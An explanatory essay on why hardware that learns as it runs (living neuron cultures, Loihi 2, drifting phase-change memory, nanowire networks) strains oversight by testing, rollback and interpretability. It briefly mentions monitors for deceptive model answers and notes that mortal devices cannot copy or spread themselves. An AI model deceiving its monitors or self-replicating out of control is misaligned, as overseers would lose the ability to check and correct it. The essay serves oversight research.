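# Overseeing computing systems whose hardware keeps changing as they run

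## Hardware that learns, and what oversight assumes

A finished large language model is a file of weights, which are numbers that represent the strengths of the connections in a network. Developers set the weights by training, in which they repeatedly run the network on examples, measure its errors and adjust the numbers. They then load copies of the file onto servers to answer requests. Using a trained network this way is called inference. It doesn't change the weights, so they stay the same from one request to the next, and engineers can check this by comparing the files.

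Some computers have hardware that changes as they run. The CL1, a commercial device from the Australian company Cortical Labs, runs code on a neural culture, which is a dish of living neurons, usually in a flat layer on top of electrodes. Software sends electrical pulses to the cells and reads their activity. As the cells respond, their connections strengthen or weaken and some cells move, so the computer is slightly different after each session. Hon Weng Chong, the company's founder, told the interviewer Michael Frazis in *Living computers* that there is "no separation between training and inference".

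The substrate is the physical material that does the computing, such as transistors, memory cells, nanowires or living neurons. Plasticity is lasting change in a substrate's connections caused by its own activity. A weight in a plastic substrate is a physical property of a device or synapse, and there may be no written record of it.

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a paper from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, put the difference into two equations. The first gives the culture's response at time t:

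vₜ = b(uₜ; θₜ)

Here u is the stimulation, v is the recorded response, and θ stands for everything about the culture's present state that shapes the response. The second equation gives the state itself:

θₜ = g(iₜ₋₁; θₜ₋₁)

The input i can be the culture's own previous response, a feedback signal from the experimenter, or nothing at all, so a culture changes even when nobody is using it. This is one source of drift, which is change in a system's state or behaviour that is neither intended nor driven by a training signal. For a language model during inference, by contrast, the second equation reduces to θₜ = θₜ₋₁. Zhou and colleagues call θ a "mathematical proxy" and do not have a list of its values.

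### Four lines of research

Neuromorphic chips keep memory and computation together and usually communicate by spikes, as neurons do. Each artificial neuron adds up the spikes that reach it and sends out its own when the total crosses a threshold. Where no spikes arrive, the chip does almost no work and draws very little power. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) lists "dynamic and local learning" among the approach's advantages. Each connection adjusts locally, which saves the energy that conventional training uses to pass errors back through many layers. Several chips can rewire or reweight themselves, but how they do it, and how much, differs a good deal from chip to chip.

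Reservoir computing uses a physical system with complex dynamics, called the reservoir, without training it. An input produces a pattern of activity in the reservoir, and a separate readout, usually a simple linear layer, learns to turn that pattern into an answer. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) describes reservoirs made from a bucket of water, the body of a soft robot and an optical delay system. Fitting the readout takes little computation and typically has an exact solution, but an untrained reservoir may have to be much larger than a trained network to match its accuracy.

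This design appeals to an overseer because all the deliberate learning sits in one small layer that an ordinary computer can store. But Fischer and colleagues define the reservoir as fixed, which is more likely to be true of a water bucket than of living tissue. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes Brainoware, a platform from Indiana University researchers that uses brain organoids as the reservoir.

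An organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue grown from stem cells, here one that resembles part of a brain. Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues coined the term for computing with them in *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), which mainly sets out a research programme. Organoids from their centre at Johns Hopkins measured less than half a millimetre across and held fewer than 100,000 cells, and the programme aimed for about 10 million. At the time, they knew of nobody who had used a brain organoid as a learning system. The closest precedent was an experiment in which Cortical Labs had a flat cell culture play a simplified version of Pong. One of the benefits they expected from the field was "continuous learning during tasks", the same property that makes oversight harder.

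The names in this area overlap. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the term in its title to any closed loop in which living neurons and a computer work on a task together, and reserves "organoid intelligence" for work with organoids. By that usage, the flat cultures in a CL1 count as synthetic biological intelligence.

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system has been put into use, and it needs no unusual hardware. For oversight, it matters where the change is stored. A language model that keeps notes or looks up documents may act differently from one day to the next while its weights stay the same, and whoever runs it can read, correct or delete the notes. Weight-level learning changes the weights. Chong makes the same distinction when he contrasts his cultures with retrieval systems, though he understates what a model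 with fixed weights can do when given new text.

Industry spends far more on AI systems that stay fixed after training than on ones that keep learning. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts industry's AI spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, nearly all of it on transformers (the design behind today's language models) trained on static datasets.

### What three oversight methods take for granted

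Behavioural evaluation judges a system by its outputs on chosen inputs. An evaluator might give a model exam questions, a simulated job or an opportunity to cheat, and score the responses. The score is informative about later use only if the system in use is the one that was tested. A developer whose model is stored as a file can ensure this by releasing the exact file that the evaluator tested, but a neural culture keeps changing after the test. The test itself also alters the culture, as any other session of stimulation would.

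Rollback returns a system to an earlier state or an earlier behaviour. It normally depends on a checkpoint, a stored copy of the system's full learned state at one moment. If an update makes a chatbot abusive, the operator can restore last week's version by loading its checkpoint. This assumes that somebody saved the earlier state and that the machine can load it, and both are in doubt for a neural culture. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), a paper by users of the CL1, reports that the device has 64 electrodes, 60 of them usable, for a culture of several hundred thousand cells. A recording through those electrodes falls far short of copying every synapse. An operator might still retrain a culture into its old behaviour, but its underlying state would be new.

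Interpretability means explaining or predicting a system's behaviour from its internal activity and structure. Researchers might find a pattern inside a language model that accompanies deceptive answers, and build a monitor that watches for it. This work is slow, but it is worth doing because the finding stays true of every copy of the model for as long as anyone runs it. But in Chong's account of daily practice with neurons in a dish, cells that nothing holds in place shift and reorganise, so the people running the device have to keep checking and adjusting for their new positions. A map of which cells sit near which electrode can go out of date before anyone has worked out what the cells do.

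Ordinary AI does not fully satisfy these assumptions either. Companies swap models, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new tools, sometimes after the safety tests. But a person makes each of those changes at a definite time and can log it, whereas hardware that learns changes as a side effect of running.

### What exists in late 2026

Cortical Labs sells the CL1 as a self-contained box whose life-support system keeps the neurons alive for up to six months. Chong gives the price as around $35,000. The buyers are typically laboratories that can already culture cells. Everyone else can rent remote units through Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud* and run Python code on them from a browser. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* reports a rate of $300 a week. The fleet is small, but large enough that Zhou and colleagues could take power readings from 67 units over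 two days. They found a median draw of 22.7 watts.

Twenty units now stand in a rack at the National University of Singapore. The university's medical school, Cortical Labs and the data-centre operator DayOne showed the rack to guests on 6 August 2026 as the prototype of a "Biological Data Centre" (NUS Medicine, 2026). A professor of neuroscience at the school supervises the growth of the cells. Cortical Labs had already opened a first site in Melbourne, according to Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026). It is unknown how much computing the Singapore rack does. The announcement included no benchmark or workload comparison, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*.

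Published accounts of how many neurons a CL1 holds differ by a factor of four. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives about 800,000 per unit and 16 million for the Singapore rack. TechRadar and *Evaluating Encoding Strategies* give the same figure per unit. The university's statement contains no count.

The company's own figures suggest about 200,000 neurons per chip. Zhou and colleagues describe seeding their mixed cultures with 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons per chip, and Chong says that 200,000 is now typical, down from nearer 800,000 in the company's first paper, which reported the Pong experiment. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* also gives 800,000 for that experiment, so the larger number appears to come from the CL1's predecessor. If the Singapore cultures follow the company's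 current practice, the rack holds roughly 4 million neurons. That estimate counts the cells seeded, some of which will die.

The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out organoids instead of flat cultures. According to FinalSpark's *INSTANT ACCESS TO HUMAN NEURONS*, universities can get round-the-clock remote access to four shared organoids from $1,000 a month, plus a $1,000 set-up fee. The Next Web reports that the whole platform has 16 organoids. Sharing matters for oversight because one customer's experiment may change the tissue that another customer uses next.

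Neuromorphic chips are further along. Schottlender and colleagues count IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and SpiNNaker2 as commercially available, although Kudithipudi and colleagues describe the market as early-stage. Kudithipudi and colleagues' timeline lists 1.15 billion neurons for the largest Loihi 2 system and 5.2 billion for the largest SpiNNaker2 system. These systems have far more neurons than any dish of living neurons can hold, but a neuron on a chip is much simpler than a living one. BrainChip, another supplier, licenses its Akida design, and TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* reports that Frontgrade Gaisler is building it into chips for space.

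The living systems' abilities are modest. Zhou and colleagues got cultures to steer towards food in a simulated six-by-six grid, after trying about 1,300 combinations of stimulation settings to find 12 that worked consistently. In FinalSpark's *First Publication from a Neuroplatform User*, researchers used one organoid to tell Braille letters apart with 61% accuracy, and three organoids together reached 83%. A CL1 has also played the video game Doom, with a conventional neural network translating the game's pixels into pulses and, by Chong's account, a reinforcement learning program running alongside the cells. Chong adds that the system stopped playing without the neurons, so they contributed something. Still, a small program on an ordinary laptop could handle any of these tasks.

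### How much this matters

Around the end of 2022, Rager and Webster made an early case for taking such hardware seriously in a post on the forum LessWrong. They focused mainly on self-assembled networks of nanowires. A manufacturer makes one by placing a drop of liquid containing the wires onto an insulating surface, where they settle into a different tangle each time. Electrical activity then alters the junctions between the wires.

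Rager and Webster argued that industry might well adopt nanowire networks, because ordinary processors are running into limits of size and energy consumption, and the networks could be cheaper to make and use less energy. AI would then run on structures that nobody laid out, while safety researchers went on studying software. Rager and Webster knew of no active research on hardware-level interpretability, and they pointed out that a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing contained one paragraph on misaligned AI. They also worried that manufacturing kits for hobbyists would make it harder for governments to track who was building what. They recommended funding people already working on the hardware to work on its safety.

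They knew of no training algorithm that relied only on reweighting and rewiring a network's physical connections, and they regarded control of plasticity as the main bottleneck. Networks at the time had mostly short-term memory, which they thought made long-term self-optimisation less likely. They expected an external computer to do the training, after which the wires would only perform inference. Hardware used that way would be much more like a file of weights than a dish of neurons, though harder to copy than a file. A commenter asked whether anyone who knew the hardware could say how competitive it was. More than three years later, Schottlender and colleagues judge memristive devices, the family that includes these nanowire networks, not yet reliable enough for larger systems.

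*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026), by Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, argues that current audits already fail on neuromorphic chips. This argument does not depend on nanowires dominating the market. Auditors expect static weights that a company can hand over for inspection. With plasticity on the chip, the weights change locally during use, and the system becomes "harder to freeze, replicate, or inspect". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal's view that the problem is already urgent because these systems are moving out of the laboratory, but leaves neuromorphic hardware out of its own analysis. Their argument seems right for chips that learn in use. It is much weaker for a chip that runs weights trained elsewhere and never alters them, because the weights stay fixed even if the chip's internals are unfamiliar to an auditor.

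Some people doubt that any of this will become big enough to worry about. Abhishek Jadhav, writing for TechTarget, finds no compelling demonstration of a high-volume application in which neuromorphic computing beats the alternatives. He cites Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, on the failure of spiking systems to show repeatable gains on commercial benchmarks. Dally is not a neutral source, because Nvidia sells the competing product, but researchers who want the technology to succeed report related problems. Urgese, Fra and colleagues (2026), in *The inNuCE Research Infrastructure and the Neuromorphic MLOps for AIoT Prototyping*, attribute neuromorphic computing's limited adoption in connected devices to incompatible hardware, immature tools and experiments that others struggle to reproduce. Bloomberg puts computing with living neurons years or decades away from challenging mainstream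 technology.

The best reason to expect wider adoption is energy efficiency. TechTarget describes a test in which Loihi 2 combined data from several sensors using a hundredth of the energy a conventional processor used and a thirtieth of what a GPU used. That is an advantage in a drone or a medical device with a small battery. It helps much less with training a frontier model, because the software and methods for that job are designed for GPUs.

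The sceptics currently have the better case on catastrophic risk. A culture that needs weeks of tuning to cross a small grid shows no sign of being able to disempower anyone, and nanowire networks do not yet have the long-term memory and controllable plasticity that Rager and Webster say would justify greater concern. The problem with audits is separate because it does not depend on scale. Chong names humanoid robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection among the intended markets for biological computing. A fraud detector that drifts will start refusing honest customers whether it has 200,000 neurons or 200 billion. Jadhav forecasts that neuromorphic hardware will settle into a niche in edge devices and adaptive learning. Even if adaptive devices never make up a large share of computing, they will keep changing after their last safety test.

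## Finding out what can change, and what can be read, copied or frozen

Before testing such a device, an overseer needs an inventory of the parts that hold learned state, meaning whatever the system has acquired through training or use. Four questions matter for each part:

- Can anyone read it? Without a reading, nobody can compare today's state with the state on the day of the safety test.
- Can anyone copy it to another device? Testers can then experiment on a duplicate while the original stays in service.
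- Can anyone freeze it? If so, the operator can make sure that the system in use is the one the evaluators tested.
- Does anyone know the rule by which it changes? A known rule helps an overseer to predict the state, or at least to put limits on it, between readings.

A language model on a server can be changed, read, copied and frozen. On hardware that changes as it runs, a part may allow only some of these, such as being easy to read but impossible to freeze.

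### Digital chips that learn

Intel's Loihi 2 is a digital neuromorphic chip with up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses, spread over 128 cores. Each core stores its synapses' weights in ordinary digital memory. A circuit next to that memory, called the learning engine, can rewrite the weights while the chip runs.

The classic rule for such an engine is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Suppose neuron A sends spikes to neuron B. If A fires just before B, its spike may have helped make B fire, so the rule strengthens the connection. If A fires just after B, its spike can't have helped, so the rule weakens the connection. Both changes get smaller as the time between the spikes grows.

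The engine doesn't need a history of every spike to do this. Each spike adds a fixed amount to a number called a trace, which then decays exponentially, so the size of the trace indicates how recently the neuron fired. Intel's *Custom Learning Rules*, a tutorial for programmers, gives this example:

ΔW = −2 · x₀ · y₁ + 2 · y₀ · x₁

Here x₀ is 1 when A fires and 0 otherwise, y₀ is the same for B, and x₁ and y₁ are the traces of A and B. In the tutorial, each spike adds 16 to a trace, which decays with a time constant of 10 steps. If B fires five steps after A, A's trace has fallen to 16 × e^(−0.5), or about 9.7, and the weight rises by about 19. If A fires five steps after B, the weight falls by about 19. The tutorial's connection starts at a weight of 50, so three such pairings could double it or reduce it to zero.

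Developers can replace this rule with others, as long as each is a sum of products of quantities available at the synapse. The learning engine can apply these rules to a synapse's delay and tag as well as its weight. The delay sets how long a spike takes to arrive, and the tag is a spare variable for building more complex rules. An auditor who exports only the weights will therefore miss the delays and tags.

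Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, describe what they believe is the first system on this chip that learns from each example as it arrives. It recognises 40 categories of object in video from a robotics dataset. A conventional network with fixed weights, running on a GPU, turns each frame into a pattern of 1,280 numbers. On the chip, up to 300 "prototype" neurons can each store one such pattern in their input weights. For each new frame, the neuron with the closest match fires first and stops the others from firing, and its label is the prediction. If no stored pattern is close enough, a novelty detector assigns an unused neuron to store the new one.

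After 25 rounds, each with one clip per category, the system was 90.0% accurate. A conventional method called Replay, which retrains on stored examples to avoid forgetting, reached 90.8%, and the best conventional method reached 96.2%. On Loihi 2, each step of predicting and learning took 0.33 milliseconds and used 0.05 millijoules. Replay took 7.3 times as long and used 341 times as much energy on the GPU of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices.

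Part of this advantage comes from the algorithm. When Hajizada and colleagues ran nearly the same algorithm on both machines, Loihi 2 was 4.2 times faster and used 183 times less energy. These figures also exclude the conventional network. Even a compressed version of that network uses 6.7 millijoules per frame on the Jetson, more than a hundred times what Loihi 2 uses for learning, so the saving for a whole robot would be far smaller.

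The chip learns in a more limited way than the full algorithm does. In the full version, which so far runs only in simulation, a prototype's weights w move after each prediction it makes:

w ← w + α (r·x − |r|·y·w)

The input is x, and y measures how well it matched the prototype. The feedback r is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, so the stored pattern turns towards inputs it classified correctly and away from those it misclassified. The second term in the brackets keeps the weights from growing without limit. The learning rate α shrinks as a prototype makes more correct predictions, so reliable prototypes become hard to change.

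On the chip, software limitations restrict each prototype to a single update. The engine writes the input into the weights once, and a wrong prediction leads to a new prototype instead of a change to an old one. The engineers count this as a drawback because the system needs about twice as many prototypes, but it is close to ideal for an overseer. The learned state is a list that only grows, so comparing yesterday's list with today's shows exactly what the system has learned. The list takes up at most 384 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Under the full rule, every old entry could shift a little with each prediction, which would make a comparison much harder to interpret.

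Some of the learned state is stored off the chip, in a table on the host computer that links each prototype to its category. A copy of the weights without this table could still be used to find the winning prototype, but not its category. The host also breaks ties at random, but it uses a fixed seed, so the entire course of learning is reproducible bit for bit, according to Hajizada and colleagues. Someone with the same inputs and seed could rerun the learning and check the result.

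Reproducing a chip's learned weights is harder when the random numbers it used are unavailable. Loihi rounds some quantities randomly as it learns. *Brian2Loihi* (2021), which compares a software emulator with the first-generation chip, reports that individual weight changes differed between the two for this reason. The differences stayed constant even over long runs, so an emulator can still give a good estimate of the weights.

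Reading the weights can disrupt the chip's work. Jobs that need a whole set of weights at once run on a few small processors on the chip, and Hajizada and colleagues designed their learning rule to avoid using them because reading and rewriting weights at every update would interrupt the cores. An occasional snapshot is much less disruptive than a continuous record. Overall, Loihi 2 does well on all four questions. Its engineering doesn't fit Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal's description of on-chip learning as hard to freeze, replicate or inspect, although an outside auditor would still need the owner's tools and permission.

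### Phase-change and other resistive memory

Resistive memory stores a weight as a conductance, which is how easily current flows through a cell. When a chip applies a voltage to a cell, the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents from cells on a shared wire add up, so a grid of cells can multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step, without moving the weights.

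A phase-change cell contains a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. A short, strong pulse of current melts a small region, which cools too fast to crystallise and turns to glass. A gentler pulse turns some of the glass back into crystal. The size of the glassy region sets the cell's conductance, which persists when the power is off.

*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM research chip that holds more than four million weights, each stored in four cells. To write a weight, the chip sends a pulse, reads the cell, compares the reading with the target and adjusts the next pulse, for up to 30 rounds. The chip does no learning and runs networks that engineers have trained in software. It would be as simple to oversee as a file of weights if its cells kept the values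 they were given.

They don't, because the glass slowly settles into a more stable arrangement after it forms, whether or not the chip has power. The conductance falls according to this law:

G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−v)

Here t is the time since the chip wrote the cell, t₀ is the time of the first reading, and v is the drift exponent, which differs between materials and between cells. If v = 0.05 and the first reading is after 1 second, then after 10⁶ seconds (about 12 days) the conductance is 10^(−0.3), or about half, of its value at the first reading.

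The cell loses 11% of its remaining conductance with each tenfold increase in time. It loses the same share between the first second and the tenth as between day 12 and day 116. If a freshly written chip sits for a few days before testing, much of the drift will therefore happen before the test.

Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, measured how this affects an image classifier. They wrote its 361,722 weights into phase-change cells with an average v of about 0.06, read the cells repeatedly for a day, and ran the network in software with the measured values. Accuracy was 93.75% after 25 seconds, but with no correction it fell to 10%, no better than guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. By the drift law, the average cell had lost only about a fifth of its conductance in that time, but the loss affected every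 layer, and the signal weakened as it passed through the network.

As a simple remedy, Joshi and colleagues periodically measured the total current through some of the columns, compared it with the total at the start, and scaled up the output to compensate. This single gain correction for each layer kept accuracy above 92.6% for the whole day.

A gain correction can only repair drift that is the same in every cell. Suppose two cells start with equal conductance, with v = 0.03 in one and 0.07 in the other. After 10⁶ seconds, the first is at 0.66 of its starting value and the second at 0.38. Their total has fallen to 0.52 of its original value, so the correction multiplies both by 1.92. The total is now right, but the first weight is 27% too large and the second 27% too small. If the network subtracts one from the other, the result is more than half the size of either original weight, when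 it should be zero.

On Le Gallo and colleagues' chip, errors kept growing after they rescaled each core, because every weight drifts at a slightly different rate. Joshi and colleagues brought accuracy back up to 93.5% by running 2,600 calibration images through the network and updating the averages it uses to keep signals in range between layers. Repairs like this change the system that the evaluators tested, so the correction factors belong in the inventory with the weights.

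Reading the weights is fairly easy, since the chip has to read its cells to write them. Le Gallo and colleagues also recovered the weights from the outside, by sending 2,048 random inputs through each core and calculating which table of weights best fit the outputs. An auditor could do the same to check a chip against the developer's file. The method depends on each core doing a plain multiplication, and it wouldn't work as directly on a whole network.

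Copying is approximate because each cell is set only close to its target value. When Le Gallo and colleagues ran a photo-captioning network on a chip, the chip's average scores were almost the same as the software's, but some captions differed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. These differences hardly matter for captions, but if the concern is a rare and dangerous output, matching averages would be weak evidence that two chips behave alike.

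Temperature also changes a cell's conductance, and cells that are mostly glass are the most sensitive. Measurements in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) imply that warming the glass from 25 to 35°C would raise its conductance by about 44%. The same chip would therefore run with noticeably different weights in a hot car than in a cool laboratory.

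The same IBM group has built a cell that greatly reduces both problems by placing a carbon film 3 nanometres thick alongside the phase-change material. When the chip reads the cell, most of the current bypasses the glass and goes through the film, which is much more stable. The median drift exponent across 64 cells was 0.006, at which conductance falls by about 8% over 12 days instead of by half. The same 10 degrees of warming would change it by about 13%.

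*Amorphous phase-change memory alloy with no resistance drift* (2025) goes further and reports a chromium-tellurium alloy with no drift at any practical operating temperature. Both results come from a few laboratory devices. If manufacturers can produce either at scale, phase-change memory will nearly pass the freezing test, and this will be one of the few oversight problems that better materials can solve.

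Other resistive memories drift differently. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model of resistive random-access memory in which the average shift and the spread between cells both grow with the logarithm of time. In that model, the spread is about as large as the average shift after 12 days, so a single gain correction would leave much of the error.

### Self-organised nanowire networks

In a nanowire network, most of the change happens where two wires cross. A thin insulating layer separates their metal cores. A voltage across the crossing makes metal ions move through the layer and build up into a filament. Once the filament bridges the gap, the conductance jumps. If the filament later breaks, the crossing goes back to conducting poorly. *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* (2025), a review of nanowire and nanoparticle networks, reports that a filament typically takes microseconds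 to form or break. Weaker voltages can narrow the gap without closing it, so the conductance of a crossing depends on its history.

A second kind of change takes place inside single wires. Enough current can break a wire and leave a tiny gap, and metal ions can then migrate across the gap and reconnect the wire. *Brain‐Inspired Structural Plasticity through Reweighting and Rewiring* (Milano et al., 2020) calls these changes rewiring, which alters the paths that exist, and calls the changes at the crossings reweighting, which makes an existing connection stronger or weaker.

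Each of these changes affects other parts of the network. When one junction starts to conduct, it draws current from other routes, which shifts the voltages across neighbouring junctions and may make them switch too. *Self-organizing memristive nanowire networks with structural plasticity emulate biological neuronal circuits* (2019) attributes the network's changing connectivity to this interaction among the wires and junctions. This interaction makes the rule of change hard to use even where the physics of a single junction is clear. Milano (2025), in *In materia computing with self-organizing neuromorphic networks*, still describes it as challenging to relate a network's electrical properties to its dynamics and to what it can compute.

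Engineers can take readings only through electrodes, and there are never enough electrodes to determine the state of every junction. With 16 electrodes, an engineer can measure the resistance between 120 pairs. A network with thousands of junctions has thousands of unknown conductances, so many internal states would give the same 120 readings. More electrodes help, but each measurement needs a voltage, and voltage makes the junctions change. Engineers can keep the disturbance small by measuring with weak signals.

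Present methods cannot copy a network. No two networks settle into the same tangle, so even if we had a perfect list of one network's conductances, a second network would not have the same junctions to receive them.

Switching off the power doesn't freeze a network's state, because of the short-term memory that Rager and Webster noted. The filaments decay and the network loses much of what it stored, though broken wires probably stay broken.

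### Living neurons

The spike-timing rule on neuromorphic chips imitates one that biologists found in living cells. In a neuron, well-timed spikes let calcium into the receiving side of a synapse. The calcium triggers chemical reactions that add or remove receptors there, which makes the synapse stronger or weaker.

Homeostasis works alongside this process. When a neuron has been unusually active or quiet for hours or days, it turns its inputs down or up, which brings its firing rate back towards normal. Neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on flat cultures, also describes changes outside the synapses. In one experiment it covers, signals began to travel differently along the cells' fibres even while a drug blocked all transmission between cells.

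These processes can have opposite effects, so the same stimulus may produce different results at different times. Yaron and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which slow, regular stimulation first weakened a culture's responses and later strengthened them. An operator who checked only once would have seen just one of these changes and could have mistaken it for the overall effect.

Researchers have known since the 1990s that stimulation can change a culture. In experiments that Yaron and colleagues review, intense bursts of pulses at one spot strengthened some pathways and weakened others, and slow stimulation trained cultures to give particular responses without any reward. But cultures also change without stimulation, so to attribute a change to stimulation, an experimenter needs to know how much the same culture would have changed if left alone.

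Wagenaar, Pine and Potter made that comparison in *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays* (2006). They tried several published ways of inducing plasticity, and some new ones, on dense cultures of cortical cells, then looked for changes in the cultures' spontaneous bursts of activity and responses to test pulses. The changes after stimulation were no larger than those that happened by themselves, except with one new procedure, which quietened the spontaneous bursts by spreading gentle stimulation over many electrodes.

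The 2006 result shows that background change can be large enough to hide learning. An overseer who sees that a culture's responses have shifted since last week therefore can't assume that last week's inputs caused the shift. The result doesn't show that cultures can't learn. Other groups have since reported clear effects, and the procedure seems to matter a great deal. For example, Yaron and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which stimulation that responded to the culture's own activity produced more lasting changes than random stimulation did.

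In *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* (2009), Minerbi and colleagues used a fluorescent label to follow individual synapses in a culture for days while electrodes recorded the network's activity. The distribution of synapse sizes hardly changed, but individual synapses changed constantly, with large ones tending to shrink and small ones tending to grow. When they blocked the network's activity, the remodelling continued with only slightly smaller changes. Activity seemed to determine the direction of a synapse's change more than whether it changed at all.

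Dvorkin and Ziv later estimated how much of the change comes from activity, in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling of Glutamatergic Synapses* (2016). They studied pairs of synapses that connect the same two neurons. Both synapses in a pair receive the same spikes, so they should grow and shrink together if activity alone determined their size, but they did so only modestly. They attributed about 40% of the change in size to the synapses' particular history of activity, about 10% to processes that affect the whole cell, and the remaining 50% or so to spontaneous processes separate to each synapse.

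If that estimate is roughly right, a complete record of everything a culture has received and done would still leave half of its synaptic change unexplained. The equation that predicts a culture's next state from its inputs and last state would need a large random term. This may not carry over to a working device, because the size of a synapse is only a stand-in for its strength and these cultures weren't performing a task. Minerbi's stable distributions also suggest that a network as a whole may be steadier than its parts.

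Reading a culture is difficult even with much better electrodes than the CL1's. The densest arrays record the activity of thousands of neurons, but not the strength of the connections between them. Yaron and colleagues report a 2013 study that distinguished two kinds of short-term memory in cultures. "Fading memory" lasts only as long as activity keeps circulating, and electrodes can detect it. "Hidden memory" persists in the synapses after the activity has stopped. A silent culture can therefore hold information that electrodes can't detect until the right stimulus brings it out. Mapping the synapses in detail with an electron microscope would require killing and slicing the tissue.

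No one can stop a living culture from changing, either. Minerbi's experiment found that much of the remodelling continues even when drugs silence the culture. A culture also needs constant feeding and warmth to survive, and when it eventually dies, whatever it has learned is lost.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton called this condition "mortal computation" in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), a paper mainly about training networks without sending errors backwards through them. Ordinary computing separates software from hardware, so a program or a set of weights can run on any suitable machine and outlive each machine it runs on. Hinton calls such software immortal. Computation is mortal when the learned values work only on the particular device that learned them, so the knowledge is lost if that device breaks.

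Hinton presents this as a trade-off that engineers might want to make. Making digital computers behave identically takes a lot of energy and manufacturing effort. If each device learned to use its own components, including their quirks, factories could make the hardware cheaply and imprecisely, and it could run on very little power. Hinton suggests that mortal computation might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

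Hinton also proposed saving some of the knowledge through distillation, in which a new device learns to give the same answers as the old one to the same inputs. This copies the old device's behaviour but not its internal state, so the new device may respond differently to inputs that its training didn't cover. An overseer would have to test it as a new system.

Mortality is a matter of degree, and engineers can often choose how much to accept. Fischer and colleagues explain that developers can train a simulation of a physical network and transfer the result, but usually have to calibrate the simulation to the individual device first, which ties the values to that device. To avoid retraining every network for every chip, Joshi and colleagues added random noise to the weights during training, so that the finished network would work despite the flaws of many different chips. A company that sells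 a million devices has a strong commercial reason to do the same, because training each one separately would be slow and expensive.

Mortality mostly makes oversight harder. Testers can't set aside an exact duplicate, and if an accident destroys the device, investigators have no learned state to examine. The one real benefit is that nobody can steal a mortal system by copying a file, and the system can't spread by copying itself. Hinton has since put more weight on the advantages of digital systems. In talks in 2023 he argued that identical digital copies can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned, which separate mortal devices can do only slowly. If he is right, the most capable systems will probably stay on hardware whose learned state can be copied, and mortal computation will be used only where power is scarce or the substrate is alive.

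The table applies the four questions only to the substrates themselves. An inventory also needs separate entries for the ordinary computers attached to each substrate, including their label tables, correction factors and trained software. All four answers can be yes for these entries.

| Substrate | Can anyone read its learned state? | Can anyone copy it to another device? | Can anyone freeze it? | Is the rule of change known? |
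|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital chip with on-chip learning (Loihi 2) | Yes, though frequent reading slows the chip | Yes, if the copy includes delays and tags as well as weights | Yes | Yes, because developers program it; random rounding blurs exact predictions |
| Phase-change and other resistive memory | Yes, with some noise | Approximately; the copies then drift apart | No, though the newest cells come close | Yes on average, but each cell drifts at its own rate |
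| Self-organised nanowire network | Only in part, through its electrodes | No, because every network has a different layout | No; much of the state decays without power | For single junctions in outline, but not for a whole network |
| Living neurons | Activity yes, connection strengths no | No | No | In part; about half of the change in synapse size appears to be spontaneous |

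## Confining learning to a readout: reservoir computing

Nobody can freeze or copy the state of a nanowire network or a neural culture, so an engineer who wants control over what the system has learned might try to keep the learning outside the device. Reservoir computing does this by training only the readout. Ideally, everything the system has learned is then in the readout, which is a file. This works only if the substrate keeps responding to the same input in the same way, and some substrates do so for much longer than others.

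### The equations

The standard model of a reservoir updates its state in steps:

x(t+1) = f(W x(t) + V u(t))

Here x(t) lists the activity of every unit in the reservoir at step t, and u(t) is the input. The matrix V sets how strongly each input drives each unit, and W sets how strongly the units drive one another. The function f, often the hyperbolic tangent, compresses each result into a fixed range. In a software reservoir, a programmer fills W and V with random numbers and never trains them. In a physical reservoir, the material's response to the input replaces this calculation, and the equation only approximates that response.

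The output is a weighted sum of the activity:

y(t) = R x(t)

R is the readout, a table with one row for each output and one column for each signal. To fit it, an engineer feeds in examples with known answers y*, records the states, and finds the R that makes this total as small as possible:

Σₜ |y*(t) − R x(t)|² + β |R|²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large entries in R, and β sets how heavily. This method is called ridge regression, and it has an exact solution:

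R = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + βI)⁻¹

The columns of X are the recorded states, the columns of Y are the correct answers, and I is the identity matrix. Fitting R involves no random starting point or long series of small adjustments, so an auditor with the recordings and β can recompute R and check that it matches the developer's.

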